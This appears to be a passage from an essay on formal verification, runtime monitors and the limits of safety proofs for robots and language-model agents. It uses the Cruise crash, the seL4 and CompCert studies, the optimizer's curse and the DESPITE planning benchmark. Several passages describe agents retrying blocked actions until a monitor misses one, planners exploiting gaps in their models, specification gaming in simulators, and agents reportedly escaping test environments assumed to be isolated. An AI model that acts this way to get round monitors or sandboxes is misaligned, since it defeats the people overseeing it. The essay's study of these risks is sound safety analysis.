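Using one description for both purposes prevents engineers from proving one thing and monitoring another. Dennis and Fisher returned to this problem with colleagues in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama et al., 2025), which argues that assuring a system separately during development and operation produces fragmented arguments that cannot adapt when the system changes.

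A violated assumption is not always dangerous. Ferrando and colleagues note that a driver may press both pedals at once without causing a crash, and they leave open how a monitor should distinguish harmless violations from serious ones. If every violation stops the car, drivers will soon want to switch the monitor off.

### Language-model agents and actions nobody can undo

An agent built on a language model usually acts through software, which can make monitoring easier. Mitsch and Platzer point out that in pure software it may be enough to watch for the forbidden event itself, suspend the program when it happens and let other code handle the result. This approach would not work for a car, because a collision can't be undone.

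Language-model agents take some actions that the system can undo and some that it can't. If an agent spoils a draft, the system can restore the previous version, so checking afterwards is enough. The check has to come first when the agent is about to send a payment or delete the only copy of a record. Before a refund, the monitor could check that the customer exists, that the order belongs to that customer and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. Afterwards, it could compare the account with its earlier state to confirm that the payment service did what the agent's plan assumed.

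When a monitor blocks an action, the agent still needs a safe way to get the task done. In the study of customers' transactions that Dantas and colleagues describe, agents in most settings completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, even with up to 94% of unsafe actions blocked. An agent that doesn't have the customer's identity needs a legitimate way to get it, such as asking the customer, or needs a person who can take over the task. Otherwise it may try one forbidden action after another, and each attempt adds to the risk that the monitor will miss one.

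### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can check only what its sensors measure and its program can represent. The monitor in the cruise-control experiment receives the agent's beliefs, which another program derives from sensor data. If that program wrongly reports that the road is safe, a driver who accelerates breaks no assumption, and the monitor raises no alarm. The guarantees for noisy measurements likewise assume that every sensor stays within its stated error. Mitsch and Platzer leave the handling of faulty sensors to separate software that combines data from several sources.

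Detection can also come too late. Suppose a car must always stay at least a foot away from other cars. At speed, a monitor that triggers only when the gap shrinks to one foot may be too late to prevent a collision. It has to compare the gap with the stopping distance, which depends on the brakes and the road. If the monitor detects ice only when the car starts to brake, the car may already be too close to stop in time.

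The fallback also depends on assumptions. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can always recover from a wrong command, because it replaces the command before it has any effect. For a physical departure from the model, they prove only that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had started when the departure began. That proof also uses the model that has turned out to be wrong. If a robot's brakes have lost half their force, braking may still be the best response, but the proof no longer shows that the robot will stop in time.

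### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. The taxi's owner, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and its own dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from their reports and drew safety lessons, which both firms had excluded from their work.

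The empty taxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone before it arrived. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users.

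The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and its driver fled. The taxi's software then lost track of her and detected her only intermittently. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, about 21 feet ahead. According to Exponent, the taxi would have avoided her if it had started braking at that moment. Instead it sped up slightly, braked too late and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and she was underneath the car when it stopped.

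The taxi then carried out its fallback. Its designers wanted it to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision, which here meant pulling over. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the term only means a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The software had wrongly diagnosed a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

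Pulling over after a scrape on the side gets the car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software did not establish that. The car's body blocked its laser scanners' view of the area where the woman was. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for such failures would not have detected a problem.

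Staff in a remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for their help would have been justified, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. But a stopped car can also block traffic. Critics had attacked robotaxi companies for this, and Koopman suggests that the pressure may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly.

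Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" for the idea that the taxi should have tracked a pedestrian through such a collision. Someone might have said the same to McCarthy's critic about the hawk. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

The woman survived with severe injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

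### How much a fallback can help

Defenders of monitoring can point to how the dragging ended. The trapped woman's body resisted the car's motion, and the left front wheel spun. A check for wheel slip then switched the car to a degraded mode, which slowed it to a stop. Without this check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Like the test on the water tank, the check compared the commanded motion with the actual motion, so it caught a cause that the rest of the software had missed, even though nobody had programmed it to look for people under the car. But the car had been moving for about four seconds when the degraded mode began, and it took another three to stop.

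The defenders do not claim that a fallback is perfectly safe. They claim that it can be much simpler than the planner, so engineers can examine it more thoroughly, and that it can fail for different reasons. Let p be the probability that a trip meets a condition outside the model that would injure someone if the robot carried on. Let c be the chance that the monitor detects it in time, and s the chance that the fallback then prevents the injury. False alarms count too. Let q be the probability of one on a trip, and h the chance that an unnecessary fallback injures somebody. The risk for each trip is then about

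p·(1 − c·s) + q·h

If p is 0.001, c is 0.9 and s is 0.95, the first term is 0.000145, about a seventh of the risk without monitoring. If the monitor raises a false alarm on one trip in a hundred, and one unnecessary fallback in ten thousand injures someone, the second term adds 0.000001. If one unnecessary fallback in a hundred injures someone, it adds 0.0001, and the total is about 0.000245. The lower injury rate is probably closer for a robot that stops in an empty corridor, and the higher rate for one that stops on a staircase.

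The benefit depends heavily on the planner and the monitor failing for different reasons. If both rely on the same camera, c may be far lower in the cases where the planner goes wrong. With c at 0.5, the first term rises to about 0.0005, more than half of the original risk. Something like this happened in San Francisco, where the taxi diagnosed the impact from its tracking of objects just before the collision, and that tracking had already lost the woman. Its fallback therefore relied on the same faulty tracking as its driving. The wheel-slip check used other evidence, and so would a remote operator who watched the video before the car moved.

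Engineers can estimate c and s by staging failures, for example by wetting the floor or covering a sensor, and counting how often the robot stops in time. The estimates then apply to wet floors and covered sensors. For conditions nobody has thought to stage, they have to assume that the monitor and the fallback will do about as well.

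## Can the list of assumptions be completed?

However carefully engineers apply these methods, they still rely on some assumptions that nobody has checked, such as that a fallback will work as well in an unexpected failure as in a staged one. Supporters of formal verification think engineers can reduce these unchecked assumptions until they hardly matter, at least in systems designed with that aim. Sceptics think that unchecked assumptions are most of the problem for systems that act in the physical world.

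### The model and the world

In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a large Soviet missile attack. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this incident. A proof that the radar's software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm if the specification did not account for the moon.

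Smith distinguished the relation between a program and a model of the world from the relation between that model and the world itself. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, both written in terms of the model, so it does not show whether the model matches the world. Smith argued that logicians had a detailed theory of how programs relate to models, but that nobody had a comparable theory of how models relate to the world.

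The philosopher James Fetzer applied a similar argument to computers in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). One can prove what a program does on an abstract machine, because axioms define how that machine behaves. One must use observation, not deduction, to investigate whether a physical computer behaves like the abstract machine.

This is Hempel's proviso again. Most verifiers accept it but reply that it is true of all engineering. The equations for a bridge describe idealised beams, yet people cross bridges with confidence because engineers have tested those equations many times and know when they hold. On this view, confidence in a model should depend on how well people have tested it. This answers the objection in principle well, but it doesn't establish which models have been tested that much.

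Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who proposed "provably safe systems" with the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023, makes a stronger claim. He argues that if a system really has a safety property, then a proof of that property exists. He bases this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which concerns a set of axioms M and a statement φ:

if φ is true in every structure that satisfies M, then M ⊢ φ

A structure is any way things could be that makes the axioms true. Suppose a hospital robot is safe only because children never enter its corridor, and the axioms do not include this fact. Then some structures are ones in which the robot hits a child in the corridor. "The robot is safe" is true in our world but false in those structures, so it cannot be proved until somebody adds the missing fact. The theorem guarantees that the rules of logic can prove everything that follows from the axioms, but the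 axioms can still omit facts that safety depends on.

### Viruses, bridges and a ship without power

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals included machines that make DNA to order but provably cannot make dangerous pathogens. In 2024, Andrew Dickson replied that such strong guarantees were unrealistic in the near term for the AI threats people worry about most.

Dickson first considered the Perseverance rover, which landed safely on Mars in 2021 after engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check that bugs in the onboard software would not cause the landing to fail. But the tool covered only the software. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

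Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require knowing its starting state. Scientists at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. A map of the whole brain in the same detail would fill more than a million petabytes.

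He also doubted that anyone could specify some of the threats. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so it is unclear what a proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would have to rule out. Even a perfect proof about a DNA machine would cover only its design, and the buyer would have to take the machine apart to check whether it matched.

Omohundro replied that the fundamental physics is known, and that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together predict the result of every experiment at everyday energies. Other critics objected that nobody can calculate most everyday events from these theories. To predict how water freezes under pressure, for example, scientists rely on measurements of water. A formula fitted to measurements is reliable under the conditions measured, which again leaves open what else might occur.

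He was on firmer ground when he pointed out that proofs do not require simulations. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

In the standard model of a spring, the total energy E never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² is at most E, so x is at most √(2E/k). With an energy of 0.02 joules and a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 cm from its resting point. This two-line proof covers all future times, which no simulation could do, but it assumes that the spring never wears out and that nobody bumps the table.

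Omohundro's main answer was that designers can choose what they need to prove. A safety board would approve DNA sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the DNA machine would refuse to make anything unsigned, so it would not have to work out which sequences are harmful. The proof would then need a model of the signature check and of the machine's protection against tampering, but not of biology. The board could still approve a dangerous sequence, but that is a much smaller risk than selling machines that will make anything, as he says many suppliers do now.

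This approach suits claims about the system itself. A programmer can prove, for example, that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Many claims of "no harm" are far harder to prove because they depend on things outside the system. To prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server, the programmer would need a model of that server that includes the bug.

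Omohundro also pointed to the world's roughly five million bridges, which engineers build by written rules. A computer could check a new design against those rules and produce a proof that it complies. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still bring it down. Omohundro agreed that current rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, and he wants stricter ones with proofs that cover every attack in a specified class.

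Omohundro's own example of bad safety engineering shows how hard it is to choose a model. In 2024, a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. One critic observed that proving such a ship will not lose power is hopeless using basic physics and trivial using a circuit diagram, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro conceded that engineers cannot in general prevent physical failures. They can put a limit on the probability of failure and design the ship and the bridge so that a failure does less damage.

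Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, answered the critics in early 2025 with a more limited defence. She argued that a model does not have to be exact, as long as it allows for everything that can really happen. For the virus, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus would not infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

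Ammann's test doesn't require simulating 36 trillion cells, so Dickson was wrong to think that only a complete simulation would work. The test would still be very hard to carry out, and it covers only one way to cause harm. For example, a virus that destroys wheat could pass the test and cause a famine.

Ammann recommended the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and software. She did not think it suited chatbots, because natural language is too open, and she did not recommend it for problems that depend on what individual people do. Dickson expected formal verification to help make cars and drones safer and to keep bugs out of the programs that run power plants. The two therefore mostly agree on what to build next, and differ mainly on how much danger would remain afterwards and whether AI will soon help people model the difficult cases.

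Another sceptic complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about powerful AI in general when asked why guarantees matter. He admitted that the two claims often come from different people. His complaint is still a fair warning to anyone who reads the claims together, because success with an electricity grid would not show that the same method works for a household robot.

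### Bugs in software with a proof

Software that already has a correctness proof provides better evidence than either side's predictions. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, a group of computers work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. A computer had checked the proofs for all three prototypes.

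For more than eight months, the researchers read the code and tested the systems by duplicating and reordering network messages and making disk operations fail. They also checked whether bugs found in one system occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, although these are notoriously hard to get right and the team looked specifically for protocol bugs.

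Eleven of the bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi, for instance, periodically saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between these steps lost the data. If the operating system temporarily failed to open the snapshot file, Verdi treated the snapshot as missing and could answer requests as if nobody had ever stored anything.

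Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single duplicated message could let a user see the reply to a request without seeing the request. When the researchers reported this, the developers answered that the guarantee holds if the communication assumptions hold, and suggested ways to make them hold. The developers were right about the theorem, but users could still get wrong results when those assumptions failed.

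One crash came from code that a program had generated directly from the verified version. A server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and when it tried to fetch the missing entries from another server, the function that listed them ran out of memory. The proof had modeled a computer with unlimited memory, and the function was correct under that assumption.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that removes duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. In Chapar, a check on an example program repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so the check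 could never fail.

The other three bugs were in the verification tools. In the worst of them, the program that searches for proofs crashed, and a script misread its output as success. The tools would have accepted any program, including one that asserted something plainly false.

For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because those systems have many more features and users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the fair question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study does not answer that question, because the researchers did not measure the resources used for the proofs or what testing would have achieved with the same resources.

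It does show where testers should look. The code and specifications at the boundary typically came to only a few hundred lines, and a toolkit that tests mainly this boundary detects 13 of the 16 bugs. (The researchers built the toolkit from those bugs, so it would probably find a smaller share of new ones.)

A study of compilers comes closer to a fair comparison, because it used the same kind of test on verified and ordinary software. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs, each with a single correct meaning. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared the outputs. If the output of one version differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

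"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 bugs were reported to 11 development teams, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested silently mistranslated at least one valid program, even CompCert, which has a proof of correctness.

But CompCert's errors were in different places. Six mistranslations came from its front end, the first stage of translation, which the proof did not cover. One reversed a comparison between −1 and a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two more errors came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions containing numbers too large for a real PowerPC, although the next program in the chain rejected them. There were also a handful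 of crashes.

Yang and colleagues found none of the middle-stage errors in CompCert that they had found in every other compiler they tested. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no mistranslations. The result does not cover floating-point numbers, strings or dynamic memory, which their random programs lacked, but it is strong evidence that the proof removed a whole class of errors. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to their reports.

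### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The developers of seL4 publish their assumptions. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the computer. The developers explain that their proofs rule out several common kinds of programming error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, but that users may still expect things of the kernel that nobody has proved.

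The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the handwritten assembly code, the hardware and the boot code, which starts the machine, were correct. An older account from Trustworthy Systems explains that the proof begins only after the kernel has loaded correctly and reached a consistent initial state. The list of assumptions has since become shorter. According to seL4, users no longer have to trust the compiler, and proofs could in theory replace the remaining assumptions too. Other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the seL4 team has verified an earlier version of the boot code.

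For the kernel's C code, a computer checks that the list of assumptions is complete. People first list the points at which other programs can enter the kernel. *Which code is verified?* explains that every C function that can run from those points must then have either a proof or an explicit assumption, or the whole proof fails.

No such check exists for the hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it works as the formal model predicts, and that users keep it within its operating conditions. An unlimited number of possible faults could violate these assumptions. Omohundro himself mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. An attacker can use those flipped bits to steal cryptographic keys from software that is correct in a model where memory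 changes only when something writes to it.

Stating an assumption at least lets other people test it. seL4's proof assumes that devices with direct memory access (DMA) are absent or "do not misbehave". Such devices, which include network cards, can write to memory without going through the main processor. Meier, Liu and colleagues, in *seL4 as a CPU Driver* (2024), argue that this assumption does not match real chips, which contain many components running their own untrustworthy software. They propose to describe the actual hardware formally and derive the assumptions from that description. The resulting list may be longer, but it would be a better guide to what can go wrong.

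### Proofs written by AI

Such work used to take years of expert labour, and AI systems could greatly reduce that. Ammann cited a competition mathematics benchmark on which automated provers' success rate rose from 26% to 63% in about a year, and AI systems have become much better at mathematics since. If proofs come to require little labour, engineers can extend them to code that was previously impractical to verify. Fonseca and colleagues concluded that verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the shim-layer bugs they found.

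Making proofs easier to produce will not fix a specification that leaves something out. An AI system that writes the program, the specification and the proof could produce a check that can never fail, like the one in Chapar, and a proof checker would accept it. This is a real risk because the language-model translations that Dantas and colleagues reviewed often had correct syntax but the wrong meaning.

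One remedy is to damage a program on purpose and see whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. In the three IronFleet functions they tried, the tool took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to find a version that still passed but no longer removed duplicate requests. The tool finds program features that the specification doesn't require, but not requirements that both the program and the specification omit.

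### Why a street is harder than a compiler

A compiler translates text into instructions. Every possible input is a string of characters from a known set, so a proof about all strings covers programs nobody has imagined. The claim that the translation is correct also concerns only the text and the instructions, both inside the computer.

A robot's camera likewise produces images from a known set, since each pixel has a limited number of values. An engineer could in principle prove what the robot does for every possible image. But a safety argument concerns the people in the corridor, and different corridors can produce the same image. For example, a clear corridor may look identical to one with a glass door across it. A proof about images therefore cannot rule out a collision without an assumption about what is in front of the camera.

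Engineers also make computers behave like their models. Circuits restore slightly wrong voltages to a clean 0 or 1, and chip designers follow rules that keep the digital description accurate. Hospital staff can similarly bring a corridor closer to its model by fencing it off or keeping the floor dry. A city can't do this for all its streets without closing them to the public.

Air traffic falls somewhere in between. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. Their realistic but simplified model assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. An aircraft has far fewer kinds of obstacles to avoid than a car, so such a model is more useful, but the assumption that pilots respond correctly still needs evidence.

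People also adapt to machines. If children learn that a delivery robot always stops for them, some will jump in front of it for fun. A model of the street that was accurate before the robot arrived may no longer be accurate a month later. The C language, by contrast, stays the same when somebody builds a better compiler.

### How to measure what the model leaves out

Nobody can count the conditions missing from a model directly. But engineers can estimate how often the next one will turn up. Suppose a hospital fixes its model of a corridor and then runs the robot under supervision. On every trip, a monitor and a human observer record anything that the model does not allow, and the staff sort these surprises into kinds. If N is the number of trips and N₁ the number of kinds that occurred on exactly one trip, then

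P(the next trip brings a new kind of surprise) ≈ N₁/N

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It uses the kinds seen only once to gauge how many remain unseen. It assumes that the trips are independent, that conditions stay the same and, in this simple form, that no trip has more than one surprise.

Suppose the staff record 40 kinds of surprise in 10,000 trips. Wet floors and parked beds turn up dozens of times, but 12 kinds turn up only once. The estimated chance of a new kind of surprise on the next trip is then 12 in 10,000, or about one in 830. Adding all 40 kinds to the model doesn't change this estimate, because it concerns kinds that nobody has seen yet. If one new surprise in a hundred injures somebody, the robot will injure someone in this way about 1.2 times in 100,000 trips. A hospital with a limit of one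 injury in 100,000 trips should not accept that rate.

The number of surprises would also have to fall in later periods, which use new trips and the revised model. If the staff keep finding a dozen new kinds of surprise in every 10,000 trips, the list is far from complete. Neither the monitor nor the observer will notice everything, so the hospital should add a test by outsiders. Staff from other hospitals could stage hazards from their own incident reports without telling the engineers beforehand. The share of these hazards that the model already allows for would measure its coverage without depending on the engineers' imagination.

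These measurements could justify using a slow robot in one corridor, where a surprise usually just delays a delivery. They are much less useful for a car that is supposed to cause no more than one death in a billion hours. Even if only one in a thousand new surprises were fatal, they could occur no more than once in a million hours. Testers would need several million hours of driving to show this, and the streets would probably have changed by the time they finished.

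## Does a planner's search seek out the gaps in its model?

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next trip is like the earlier ones. A planner can break that assumption even if nothing changes in the hospital, because it chooses the trips. It compares many plans and picks the one that looks best, which may look best only because the model omits its flaws. The robot would then meet unmodelled conditions more often than if it chose its routes at random.

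### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know a simple version of this problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. The paper's simplest case has three options of equal value. Each estimate differs from the true value by a random error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three is usually too high, and on average it exceeds the true value by 0.85.

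Comparing more plans makes this worse. If n plans are equally good and their errors are independent, the chance that every error is below x is

Φ(x)ⁿ

where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. From this, one can calculate the average size of the largest error, which is the amount by which the planner overrates the plan it chooses:

| Plans compared | Average overrating, in standard deviations |
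|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, likewise gives about two standard deviations for 30 options.

Suppose a robot chooses among 100 routes, each with a true injury risk of one in 100,000, and the standard deviation of its risk estimates is a factor of three in either direction. The lowest of the 100 estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too low, so the route that looks safest appears 3^2.5, or about sixteen, times safer than it is. Its estimated risk is about one in 1.6 million, which passes a limit of one in a million, although its true risk is ten times that limit.

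The problem is smaller when some plans are better than others, because the best plan then often has the highest estimate too. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) considers three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The chosen option is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. With true values three standard deviations apart, these figures are 98% and 0.07. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the problem shrinks more slowly as the true values move apart than Smith and Winkler first reported.) Errors that affect every plan equally don't change how the plans rank. If the model underestimates the risk of every route by the same factor, the planner still picks the right route, though it is too confident about it.

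Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods before relying on it. Let μ be the average true value of plans of this kind, s the standard deviation of their true values, and σ the standard deviation of the errors. If both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

μ + (estimate − μ) · s²/(s² + σ²)

If s and σ are equal, a plan that looks 2.5 units better than average is adjusted to only 1.25 units better. When every estimate has the same σ, this adjustment doesn't change the ranking, so the planner chooses the same plan but no longer overrates it. The lower estimate may be enough for a safety limit to reject the plan. But someone has to supply σ, because it, like the residual probability, cannot come from the model.

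### Precautions that look like wasted time

Assuming that the model's errors follow a bell curve is optimistic, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. But a hazard missing from the model can produce a large error for one plan and none for the others.

Suppose the cleaners have just polished a corridor, and the staff are walking round it. The robot's model includes how crowded each corridor is but not whether its floor has been polished. In the model, the polished corridor is the emptiest in the building. A robot that picked corridors at random would seldom use it, but a robot that looks for the quickest route will choose it.

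Suppose one plan in a thousand has a hidden hazard of this kind, and any such plan looks better to the planner than all the ordinary ones. The planner will then choose a hazardous plan whenever its search includes one. If it compares ten randomly chosen plans, the chance of this is about 1%. If it compares 10,000, it is almost certain to choose a hazardous plan, even though the model and the building are the same.

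A planner's search seeks out a gap in its model only when the missing hazard, or people's response to it, makes the plan look better. If a loose ceiling tile affects neither traffic nor speed, the planner has no reason to go under it or to avoid it. But precautions usually take time or effort. People slow down, take a longer route, lock a drawer or ask a colleague to check. A planner whose model omits the reason for a precaution counts only the time and effort, so skipping the precaution looks like an improvement.

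The same effect has occurred in simulators. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites systems that learned to swim or move around in simulated environments by getting free energy from errors in the simulated physics. Nobody had told the systems where the errors were, but the search kept movements that exploited them because those movements scored better.

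A learned model, which a program fits to recorded data, can be wrong wherever the data are sparse. If a robot's records cover speeds up to 1 m/s, the model's predictions about cornering at 2 m/s are guesses. Some guesses will be too favourable, and a planner that tries many speeds and turns will tend to pick those. More data from ordinary trips may not help, since the planner can keep choosing movements that the data do not cover.

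### The bridge nobody mentioned

A planner can also find something useful that the designers left out of its model. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy called the man who answers the puzzle with a bridge "an inventive dunce". The man raises unmodelled obstacles, such as a leak in the boat. He also proposes *unmodelled means*, which are ways of getting something done that exist in the world but not in the model, such as using the bridge or letting the others hang onto the outside of the boat while two people row.

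Actions missing from a model hardly matter to a claim that a plan will succeed, but they matter much more to a claim that an agent will do no harm. If six people can cross a river by boat, they can still do so when there is a bridge upstream. Now suppose a guard has to keep them on their side, and he locks the boat away. In a model where the boat is the only way across, he can prove that nobody will cross, but the proof doesn't help him if the travellers know about the bridge.

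The guard's claim also covers far more than a claim about a single plan. To show that an agent is harmless whatever it decides to do, one has to show that every plan open to it is harmless:

for every plan π in Plans(M): M, A ⊢ no harm from π

Plans(M) contains only sequences of actions that the model describes. If the agent can do anything else, the proof doesn't cover it.

A planner that searches only M will never propose the bridge, because M does not contain one. The danger arises when the agent plans with a richer description of the world than the proof uses. Language models have such a description, since their training text covers bridges, helicopters and computer networks whether or not a safety case includes them. Restrictions can make an unlisted route more attractive by slowing or blocking all the listed ones. In 2026, laboratories reported that agents under test had reached outside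 systems from environments that testers had assumed were isolated.

### Does a better planner know better?

There is a reasonable case, however, that more capable planners are safer. The broad knowledge that lets a planner think of using a bridge also includes the facts that bridges can be closed and that polished floors are slippery. A capable planner can use such facts to reject a bad plan. It can also observe its surroundings before acting, or choose a plan that lets it check its assumptions along the way.

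The optimizer's curse gives this argument some support. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the plans are equally good, the planner overrates its choice by the standard deviation of the errors multiplied by the figure in the table. Going from 10 plans to 10,000 multiplies that figure by 2.5, so the planner that compares more plans overrates its choice by less if its errors are less than 40% as large. It seems reasonable to expect that of a much better planner. But more accurate estimates of distances and traffic don't help with the polish, so for hazards of that kind the planner needs the missing fact and has to use it.

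*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use facts from which they could infer a danger. Its benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 planning tasks for robots. Each task gives the model a problem in the planning language PDDL that includes such facts but not the rules for what counts as dangerous. A program then checks the finished plan against those rules.

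In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. It can leave the knife on the table or shut it in a drawer. Both plans achieve the goal, but only the second keeps the knife away from the child. The other tasks draw on household-robot benchmarks, American hospital records of injuries, and a database of social norms, so they also cover dangers such as invading someone's privacy.

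Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Five models produced workable plans for more than 90% of them:

| Model | Tasks with a workable plan | Share of workable plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (thinking) | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

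Gemini 3 Pro Preview almost never failed to find a workable plan, yet its plan was dangerous in about 28% of the tasks.

A weak planner might seem unsafe in this test only because few of its plans work. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked for danger assuming that the preconditions of every action held, so they could assess even plans that could not be carried out. Among the 18 open-source models, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share of plans that avoided danger in this check ranged only from 38% to 57%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters found workable plans for 52.5% of the tasks and avoided danger in 52.0%, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters found workable plans for 0.5% and avoided danger in 41.4%. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

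These results are evidence against the idea that knowledge is enough for safe planning. Any of the leading models could presumably explain why one should not leave a knife near a child, but they did not reliably use such knowledge when they planned. The benchmark also provides some evidence that models skip precautions because of the extra actions involved. A typical task takes about five actions, and the safe plan needs one more than the dangerous plan. Models chose a dangerous plan more often when safety required more extra actions.

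When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks, the share of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still found workable plans almost every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 points. The added actions were harmless, so the models apparently gave less attention to the danger already in the tasks.

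However, DESPITE does not test conditions that are missing from the model, because every task contains the facts needed to infer the danger. It also does not measure the effect of search. A direct test would have a planner write 1, 10 or 100 candidate plans for each task and choose the one it rates highest. If the search seeks out gaps, the share of chosen plans that are dangerous should rise with the number of candidates and exceed the share among all workable candidates.

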